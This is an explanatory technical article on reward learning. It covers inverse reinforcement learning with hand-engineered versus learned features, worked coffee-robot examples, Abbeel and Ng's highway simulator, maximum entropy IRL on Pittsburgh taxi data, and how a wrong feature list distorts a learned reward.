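# Hand-Engineered and Learned Features in Reward Learning

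## Rewards, features and what a learner must infer

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses evidence to estimate what people want, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote out in full. The evidence can be a person's own behaviour or their judgments about the system's behaviour. The system uses this evidence to build a reward function, which scores situations or whole courses of action by how desirable they are. A second process then searches for behaviour that scores well. Roboticists use reward learning to adapt robots to the people who work beside them, and chatbot companies use a version of it to train language models on human ratings.

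People turn to reward learning because good reward functions are hard to write. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of cars merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might award a point for each action that brings the speeds of two cars closer together and deduct a point for each action that drives them apart. This formula leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to adjust it, probably more than once. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the same difficulty with a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward function that works on the robot's sensor readings.

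### States, actions and policies

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Its user cares about how far the coffee stays from the laptop, how much the cup tilts, and efficiency, meaning not wasting movement. Robotics papers often use this example. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used it to explain their method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a version with a person standing near the laptop.

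The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in (the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the objects), the actions open to the agent (small movements of the joints), and the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a starting state, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A run of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, or simply a path. The discounted total of its rewards is the return:

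G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy specifies, for each state, which action the agent takes or the probability of each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for an optimal policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) presented early algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observed behaviour usually comes from demonstrations, in which the user guides the arm by hand or steers it remotely to move the mug the way she wants.

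Demonstrations require a person who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated bodies with many joints and nothing like a human shape. Few people can demonstrate a good gait for such a body, but they can still recognise one. So the researchers showed people two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. These pairwise comparisons are the second main source of evidence about rewards.

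### Feature map and readout

A raw state is an awkward thing to score. For the arm it might be a list of joint angles and object positions, or a camera image made of a great many pixel values, and almost none of those numbers matters to the user by itself. Researchers therefore split the reward into two steps:

r(s) = g(φ(s))

The first step, the feature map φ, turns the state s into a short list of numbers called features, each describing one aspect of the situation. The second step, the readout g, turns the features into a single reward. In the simplest readout, the reward is the weighted sum w·φ(s), where w contains one weight per feature.

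The features for the coffee task are easy to state. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) defines the laptop feature as the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, which matters only within 0.3 metres. The feature excludes height because a mug held a metre above a keyboard can still spill onto it. Merker and colleagues measure the cup's tilt by projecting the hand's vertical axis onto the true vertical, which gives 1 for a level cup and 0 for a cup on its side. Path length can serve as the efficiency feature.

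Any reward function can be written in this two-step form, because φ can copy the state unchanged and g can compute the reward from it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, count this identity map as the most general feature map. Designs therefore differ in where φ comes from. In the older design, an engineer writes the formula for every feature before learning begins, and only the weights are learned from data. In end-to-end reward learning, which usually trains one neural network from raw input to reward, φ and g are learned together. Mixed designs also exist. Merker and colleagues note that the features in their weighted sum could come from an engineer, from an earlier round of learning, or from a language model given a description of the task.

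The choice of features matters because the readout g cannot recover information that the feature map φ discards. If two states have the same feature values, φ(s) = φ(s′), every possible g assigns them the same reward. A large neural network that takes only tilt and path length as inputs can combine those two numbers in any way, but it cannot distinguish a mug above the laptop from a mug above bare wood. Bobu and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing a finite set of features rules out most of the space of reward functions, however powerful the function that combines them.

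### How behaviour becomes evidence

To get from a demonstration to a reward, the learner needs some assumption about how people's wishes show up in what they do. Perfect optimality is too strong, since hands wobble and attention drifts. The common assumption is that people are noisily rational: they tend to choose better options, and a much better option wins more reliably than a slightly better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance that a person chooses option c as

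P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks an option with the highest reward. With β at 1, a path that beats its only rival by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points raises that to 95 per cent.

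The same formula covers both kinds of evidence, and Jeon and colleagues show that only the set of options changes. In a comparison the person chooses between two clips, while in a demonstration she implicitly chooses among all the paths the arm could have taken. A demonstration therefore tends to rule out more rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person makes no mistakes, one comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and a demonstration is equivalent to many comparisons. However, nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

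Given the formula, the learner can infer the reward using Bayes' rule. It starts with some belief over possible rewards, calculates how probable the observed choice would be under each, and shifts its belief towards the rewards that make the choice likely. Often it skips the full calculation and keeps only the most likely reward, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The noisily rational model is still in use. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a version that describes a person who is still finding out what she likes.

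The model is convenient but has known faults. It assumes that a rater's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the gap between options widens, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. The model also came from econometrics, where the options are few and distinct, whereas paths are numerous and often similar. Bobu et al. (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that the model treats nearly identical paths as separate options, so a group of similar paths can gain probability just because it is large.

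How much harm a wrong model does is less settled. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is especially harmful, but also that a noisily rational model with β estimated from data can approximate many systematic human biases. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), however, argues that if a model cannot account for people's behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. Estimating β seems to be an easy improvement, but it will not correct for mistakes that run consistently in a direction the model cannot express.

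### One path, three rewards

Even with a perfect model of the user and unlimited data, the learner would still find the reward ambiguous. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and their simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same return under it and is therefore optimal, so this reward is consistent with any behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell in 1998 with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

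The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward, which predicts aimless behaviour, but other ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an infinite path, the discounted sum of these additions is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two rewards produce the same noisily rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by changes that preserve the average reward of each action in each state.

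This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). A learner that needs only a good policy for this desk can therefore tolerate ambiguity from potential shaping. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the rewards that fit the data recommend different behaviour somewhere the learner will later have to act.

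The coffee task shows how easily that happens. Suppose the mug starts half a metre to one side of the laptop's centre and finishes half a metre to the other side, and a circle of radius 0.3 metres surrounds the laptop. The straight path is 1.0 metre long, with 0.6 metres inside the circle, and the shortest way round is about 1.2 metres. On either route the arm can hold the cup level or tip it by 20 degrees, which makes four paths. The user demonstrates the detour with a level cup. Bobu and colleagues name three explanations for a demonstration like this. She may want the coffee away from the laptop, like the cup upright, or like curved paths. With made-up weights, reward A deducts 5 points per metre inside the circle, reward B deducts 0.15 points per degree of tilt, and reward C adds 15 points for each metre beyond the first.

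| Path | Metres inside circle | Tilt | Length | A: avoid laptop | B: level cup | C: curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, level (demonstrated) | 0 | 0° | 1.2 m | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour, tilted | 0 | 20° | 1.2 m | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Straight, level | 0.6 | 0° | 1.0 m | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight, tilted | 0.6 | 20° | 1.0 m | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Under each reward, the demonstrated path ties for first place with one other path and beats the remaining two by three points. With β at 1, the noisily rational model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.48 under A, B and C, and 0.25 under the zero reward. The demonstration is therefore evidence against the zero reward but doesn't distinguish among A, B and C.

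More demonstrations would help test reward B. A user who cared only about tilt would take the straight path about half the time, so if she never takes it, B on its own becomes implausible. More demonstrations at this desk would not separate A from C, because C equals A plus 3 on every path in the table, and adding a constant to every option leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the laptop were moved to a shelf, however, reward A would send the arm straight across, while reward C would still send it around an empty patch of desk. On another desk, that detour might carry the mug over the laptop.

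The feature map determines which of these explanations are available before the learner sees any data. Suppose an engineer lists laptop distance, tilt and path length, and allows path length only a negative weight on the assumption that nobody wants wasted movement. Reward C drops out, and one demonstration already favours a user who cares about both the laptop and the cup. If the engineer forgets the laptop, A drops out instead, and the learner can account for the detour only by giving extra length a positive weight. If φ has to come from camera images, all three rewards remain possible, along with many that no engineer would think to write, such as a preference for one edge of the desk or for the better-lit side. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a learner in this last case needs a very large amount of data, diverse enough to separate the user's real reasons from the others.

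## Linear rewards over features a designer chooses

Once an engineer has chosen the features and defined the reward as their weighted sum, the learner only has to find the weights. Researchers developed the basic methods for this between 2000 and 2008. The first, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, grew out of the more general problem of determining which rewards are consistent with a given policy.

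### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell began without features. They assumed a finite list of states, one reward number per state, known transition probabilities and complete knowledge of the expert's policy. Suppose we relabel the actions so that this policy takes an action called a₁ in every state. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state i and every other action a,

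(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) · (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, P_a(i) is the list of probabilities of each next state after action a in state i, and P_a₁ is the table of those probabilities for action a₁. I is the identity matrix.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state. Under the expert's policy, the values satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, because an agent collects the reward of its current state and then the discounted value of the next one. Solving for V gives (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, the right-hand part of the formula. The bracket on the left compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. The inequality therefore holds when a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

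Suppose a desk has only two positions for the coffee mug, one clear of the laptop and one near it, and two actions, each moving the mug to one of them. The user always chooses the clear position. The inequality then reduces to r(clear) ≥ r(near). Rewards of 0 and −5 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. Komanduru and Honorio show that whenever some reward makes a policy strictly better than the other policies, infinitely many rewards do, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

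Ng and Russell picked one reward from this set with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they looked for the reward that creates the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty λ on the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. On the two-position desk, any λ below 2 pushes the rewards to opposite ends of the permitted range, and any λ above 2 sets both to zero. The size of the difference between the rewards therefore depends on the designer's settings, since the user's behaviour determines only which position has the higher reward.

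A table with one reward per state is no use for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. For such cases Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a combination of basis functions, which are features in the sense used here:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The designer supplies each φ and the learner looks for the α values. Expectation is linear, so a policy's value under this reward is the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature were the whole reward. The optimality conditions are therefore linear in the α values, but there are still infinitely many of them, since each state contributes its own. The remedy, given in Parr's lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), is to check the conditions on a sample of states and penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

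Real users give a few demonstrations rather than a complete policy. Ng and Russell's last algorithm estimates the expert's return from these demonstrations and chooses reward weights under which the expert does much better than a set of computer-generated policies. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. Four years later, Ng and his student Pieter Abbeel published a version of this loop with a guarantee.

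### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from pedestrians and other factors. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Copying a recorded drive would not work, because the traffic differs every time.

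They assumed a list of k features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a true reward w*·φ(s) with unknown weights w*. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This costs little, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. For any policy π they defined the feature expectations

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

which is a list of k numbers, one discounted total per feature, averaged over the paths the policy might produce. The value of the policy follows in two steps. Its expected return is E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ], and because w is the same at every moment, it can move outside the average. The result is w·μ(π).

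Suppose a mug takes four steps across the desk and is near the laptop during the two middle steps, with the cup level throughout. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total for "near the laptop" is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the total for "cup level" is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. With weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the return is about 0.86, the same as the sum of the four discounted rewards. Because the reward is linear, the path affects the return only through these totals, so two policies with the same totals have the same value even if their paths differ.

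This makes it possible to match an expert without knowing what the expert wants. If the learner finds a policy π̃ whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then for every permitted w

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. If the learner's totals differ from the expert's by 0.03 on one feature and 0.04 on the other, the distance is 0.05, so their returns differ by at most 0.05. The largest difference under any permitted weights is actually 0.04, which occurs when a user puts all her weight on the second feature.

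The learner then has to find such a policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

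Each policy, including the expert's, is a point in a space with one axis per feature. Step 2 looks for the flat boundary that separates the expert's point from all the others with the widest gap. Support vector machines, a common classification method, solve the same problem. Step 4 finds the policy that goes furthest in the direction of the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and they bounded the number of demonstrations it needs.

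The algorithm returns a collection of policies. For any permitted reward, at least one of them performs within ε of the expert, but which one may depend on the reward. The designer can look through the collection and choose a policy. Alternatively, a program can weight the policies so that their average feature totals come as close as possible to the expert's, then use those weights to pick one at random at the start of each trip. This mixture satisfies the guarantee, but its individual trips may not resemble the expert's. For example, if she spends 30 per cent of every trip in the left lane, an equal mixture of a policy that never uses that lane and one that stays there 60 per cent of the time matches her average.

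Abbeel and Ng pointed out that their algorithm need not recover the true weights, because its guarantee depends only on matching the totals. They motivated their approach with the common belief that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task, but the guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the totals. If the laptop in the coffee example moves to a shelf, two sets of weights that were equally good on the old desk can lead to different paths. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the listed features, or close to one.

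### Five ways to drive on a simulated highway

To test the algorithm, Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive on the left or right verge. Because it cannot slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features record which lane or verge the car is in. Another ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in steps of one car length from seven lengths on one side to two on the other, with zero meaning a collision.

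One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The simulator sampled ten times per second, so each demonstration had 1,200 samples. In the "nice" style, he put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and the verge, in that order. In the "nasty" style, he hit as many cars as possible. The other styles were to keep to the right lane but leave the road to avoid hitting cars, to drive on the right verge but return to the road to hit cars, and to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection.

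The table gives their results for six of the fifteen features in the first two styles. The figures for the five lane positions add up to 1 in each style, apart from rounding, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

| Feature | Nice: driver | Nice: learned policy | Nice: weight | Nasty: driver | Nasty: learned policy | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
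| Left verge | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.044 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.110 |
| Left lane | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.008 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.032 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.058 |
| Right verge | 0.066 | 0.076 | −0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

The nice driver's weights follow the order of his stated priorities, though the middle and left lanes are almost tied. The nasty driver's collision weight is large and positive. In the middle-lane style, where the driver ignored other cars, the collision weight was close to zero (0.009) and the middle lane's was 0.81. Abbeel and Ng wrote that such values "generally make intuitive sense", but warned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The warning is needed for the nasty driver, whose penalty on the left verge is almost half as large as his reward for a collision,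 although the style had nothing to do with verges. A driver who wants to hit cars probably stays where the cars are, and the algorithm cannot distinguish this from a dislike of the verge.

The learned policies matched the demonstrated behaviour well but unevenly. The learned nasty policy collided slightly more often than its teacher and spent 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane, compared with his 47 per cent. Abbeel and Ng reported that the algorithm reproduced every style "qualitatively", but they could not score the policies because nobody had written down a true reward. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers usually measure success by the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward, which they can calculate only when they already know that reward.

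All five styles concern lanes and collisions, which are exactly what the fifteen features describe, so the simulator did not test the feature list. Researchers soon applied the approach to harder problems. Arora and Doshi cite a remote-controlled helicopter as the application that drew wide attention to IRL. Its developers learned an expert pilot's weights over 24 features from flight recordings and used the resulting reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

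### Choosing among behaviours that match

Many different behaviours can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing between them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from route planning. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached the monthly totals.

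The same group's maximum entropy method removes this freedom. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't supply. When the outcome of each action is certain, that distribution is

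P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f_ζ is the sum of its features, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational formula with every path as an option and β folded into the weights.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ). When the weights change, the first term changes at the rate f_ζ, the demonstrated feature counts. The second changes at the rate of the average feature counts over all paths, each weighted by its probability under the current weights. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

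demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

The learner raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature the expert collects less of. When the model's totals match the expert's, the gradient is zero and learning stops. Because the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again.

In the desk example, ignoring tilt, the straight path has 0.6 metres inside the circle around the laptop and the detour has none. The user takes the detour nine times out of ten, so her average is 0.06 metres per trip. With a weight of zero on this feature, the model gives each route a probability of one half, and the expected distance is 0.3 metres. The gradient is 0.06 − 0.3 = −0.24, so the weight falls. It settles at about −3.7 points per metre, where the straight path has a probability of one in ten and the expected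 distance matches the user's average of 0.06 metres. If she had taken the detour all ten times, no finite weight would match her average exactly, and the learner would keep lowering the weight indefinitely. In practice, learners limit the weights, for example by penalising large ones.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues calculated the expected counts without listing every path. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination, computing for each state the combined weight of all paths from that state to the destination, which gives the probability of each action. It then works forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each state. This calculation requires the learner to know how actions change the world.

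Their method also differs from earlier ones in how it treats branching routes. If three equally good routes connect two places and two of them share their first road, a model that chooses one action at a time gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, because it splits the probability evenly between the two roads at the first junction. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an improvement, since equally good behaviour should be equally likely. The improvement is less clear when the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, and *LESS is More* objects to counting such similar paths separately.

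When actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula above is only an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, models an agent that learns the outcomes of chance events only as they happen. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

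### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, which covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the city's road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves between segments). As far as they knew, no earlier IRL study had used so much demonstrated behaviour.

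They described each route with 22 numbers: the miles it covers on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and how many times it goes straight, left, right, hard left and hard right. The learner found one set of negative rewards for all 25 drivers. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, the researchers trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

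The model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The table compares it with three alternatives. One chose the fastest route based on road speeds. The maximum margin method looks for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than any other. The action-based method predicts one turn at a time, and the row below it shows results for the route with the highest reward under the weights that method learned.

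| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant, but not all of them were large. On the stricter measure, the action-based method, which also learned costs for the same features, scored nearly eight percentage points higher than the fastest route, and maximum entropy added about two more. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what drivers care about rather than from the particular method. Almost half of the test trips still differed from the prediction by more than a tenth of their length.

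The companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same drivers with more features. The researchers first asked 21 students for their preferred route between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose any one route, and only six made the same choice in every situation. The researchers therefore added features for accidents, congestion and closures, and copies of existing features that counted only at certain times of day or on certain days of the week. With the destination known, the model predicted the driver's next turn correctly 91.0 per cent of the time without these additions and 93.2 per cent with them. Random guessing scored 46.4 per cent.

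### What linearity made possible

Researchers chose the weighted sum as much for mathematical convenience as from a belief about human preferences. The learner can reduce any number of demonstrations to k feature totals, because no other property of a path affects its reward. In maximum entropy IRL with deterministic outcomes, a reward that is linear in its weights also makes the learning problem convex, so the learner can't get stuck in a poor local solution, whatever weights it starts from. This isn't guaranteed when the reward is an arbitrary function of its parameters, as in a neural network.

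A weighted sum also has few parameters, so it needs less data to estimate them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* compared it with a model that predicts each turn from what drivers had done before at the same junction on the way to the same area. With the whole city as a single area, that model was right 85.8 per cent of the time. With a grid of four million small areas, its accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent, because most combinations of junction and area had few or no past trips. A weighted sum can learn its weight for hard left turns from every such turn in the data and apply it to streets that no driver in the study had used. In a simple grid test, Abbeel and Ng's method likewise came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions.

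Finally, a designer can read the weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights learned from taxi data into seconds of driving, with interstate travel fixed at 65 miles per hour, so that turns and road types share a single scale. Each additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets. An engineer who found no penalty for hard left turns would have good reason to look for a mistake, although a sensible-looking weight can also have the wrong cause, as the verge penalty in the driving simulator shows.

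The reward is linear in the features but doesn't have to be linear in the underlying situation. Abbeel and Ng split the distance to the nearest car into ten yes-or-no features, each with its own weight, so the reward could rise and fall with distance in any pattern at that resolution. If drivers avoid the interstate only during rush hour, separate weights for "interstate" and "rush hour" cannot capture this, so the designer has to add a feature for interstate miles during rush hour, as Ziebart's group did. The designer must therefore build any curvature or interaction into the features before learning starts.

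Abbeel and Ng noted that a linear reward with one feature for every pair of state and action could express any reward, but the number of weights would then grow with the size of the world, losing the advantage of having few parameters. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* went partway, giving each road segment its own feature to capture anything drivers liked or disliked about a road that the other features missed. It used a penalty to keep the weights on these features small.

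Abbeel and Ng described learning rewards that are nonlinear in the features and constructing features automatically as an important open problem. Ziebart and colleagues planned to include context such as the time of day and the weather, and to derive features specific to a region or a single road. These additions could explain why drivers avoid a certain road only at rush hour, or a steep one in winter weather.

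## What happens when the feature list is wrong

An engineer can get a feature list wrong in four ways. She can leave out something the user cares about, or include something the user doesn't care about. She can define a feature too narrowly, so that it covers laptops but not phones. Or she can pick the right features but record them on scales that make an important one look small. These errors cause different problems, and some go unnoticed for a long time.

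### A preference with no feature to hold it

Suppose an engineer lists only two features for a coffee robot, cup tilt and path length. Nine times out of ten, the user takes a 1.2-metre detour around her laptop instead of the 1.0-metre straight path, and she keeps the cup level on both. Length is the only listed feature that differs between the routes, so a maximum entropy learner gives it a weight of about +11 points per metre, which makes the detour nine times as likely as the straight path. On an empty desk, the learned reward is then 5.5 points higher for a 1.5-metre loop than for a 1.0-metre path, so the model predicts that the user will take the loop more than 99 per cent of the time.

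In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found the same problem when people push a moving arm to correct it. After each push, the learner compares the arm's planned path with the path the push implies, and shifts each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two. In one of their examples, the robot's only relevant feature was distance from the table, while the person was pushing to keep a mug upright. Such pushes also move the arm slightly up or down, so the learner wrongly changed the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

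### How much a missing feature can cost

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, but they also considered a reward that only comes close to one:

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s)

Here e(s) is the part of the reward in state s that the weighted sum misses. Abbeel and Ng state that the learned policy's performance then falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to e_max, the largest such error in any state.

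The reasoning takes two steps. A policy's return is now w*·μ(π) plus the discounted total of the leftovers along its path. Matching the expert's feature totals keeps the difference in the first part below the tolerance ε. In the second part, the worst case is that the expert gains e_max at every step while the learner loses it at every step. Discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

shortfall ≤ ε + 2·e_max / (1 − γ)

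Abbeel and Ng limit rewards to between −1 and 1, so with γ at 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the part of the reward that the features miss is never larger than 0.01, the second term of the performance bound is at most 0.2, or 1 per cent of that range. This guarantee is useful when the features miss only a weak preference, such as a slight liking for one side of the desk.

The bound is much less useful for the laptop. Suppose the user's reward is −1 whenever the mug is above the laptop and 0 everywhere else, and the mug is above the laptop in only three states in a thousand. A reward that ignores the laptop is wrong by just 0.003 on average, but the bound depends on the error in the worst state. If the listed features have the same values above the laptop as above bare wood, any weighted sum of them gives both places the same reward. The largest error is smallest when that reward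 is −0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both places. The second term of the bound is then at least 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10. Since this user's returns can only lie between −10 and 0, the bound holds even for the worst possible behaviour.

The actual loss can come close to that. Suppose the robot moves the mug for two steps and then holds it in place indefinitely. In the demonstrations, it stops above bare wood and earns a return of 0. A policy that stops at the same distance in another direction, above the laptop, matches every feature total exactly but earns −8.1. The demonstrations do little to prevent this, because a careful user never puts the mug above the laptop, so the data contain no examples of the states that matter most.

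### Features that don't matter, and features that cover too little

An extra feature does harm when it happens to correlate with something the user cares about. Suppose a robot has two yes-or-no features, "passes over the laptop" and "passes the bowl", the bowl sits beside the detour around the laptop, and the user takes the detour nine times in ten. A maximum entropy learner that starts with both weights at zero changes them by equal and opposite amounts at each update, and they settle at −1.1 for the laptop and +1.1 for the bowl. The detour then scores 2.2 points higher than the straight path, which exactly predicts the user's choices. If someone takes the bowl away, the margin halves. If someone moves the bowl next to the straight path, the two routes score the same.

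Demonstrations on other desks, with the bowl in other places, would separate the two features, but they take the user time to give. Abbeel and Ng found a similar problem in a grid test with 64 features, only about a tenth of which affected the reward. Their method needed fewer demonstrations when they specified those features in advance.

A feature that is too narrow can work well for a long time. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a user who wants a robot to keep coffee away from all electronics. She has already told the robot about her laptop, so it has a laptop feature. Then a phone appears in the same spot as the laptop. A path that avoids one also avoids the other, so the user sees nothing to correct. The mistake becomes visible only when someone removes the laptop, because the laptop feature does nothing to keep the coffee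 away from the phone.

The researchers used simulated tasks like this to test FLEX, a method in which a language model turns a person's typed corrections into edits that add, broaden or remove features. The first test used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a stove and a kettle, and a fridge was irrelevant. In another, it had to avoid lava and a swamp, and a meadow was irrelevant. Each method started with a faulty feature list and received one correction, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The method edited the list, and the learner then fitted weights to simulated expert demonstrations.

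The experiment compared FLEX with a method that could only add features and with one that started from an exhaustive list and could only remove features from it. Scores are averaged over five random layouts and range from 0, the worst possible behaviour under the true reward, to 1, the best.

| Fault in the starting list | Add only | Remove only | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
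| Surplus feature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Missing and surplus | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Missing and too narrow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Surplus and too narrow | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

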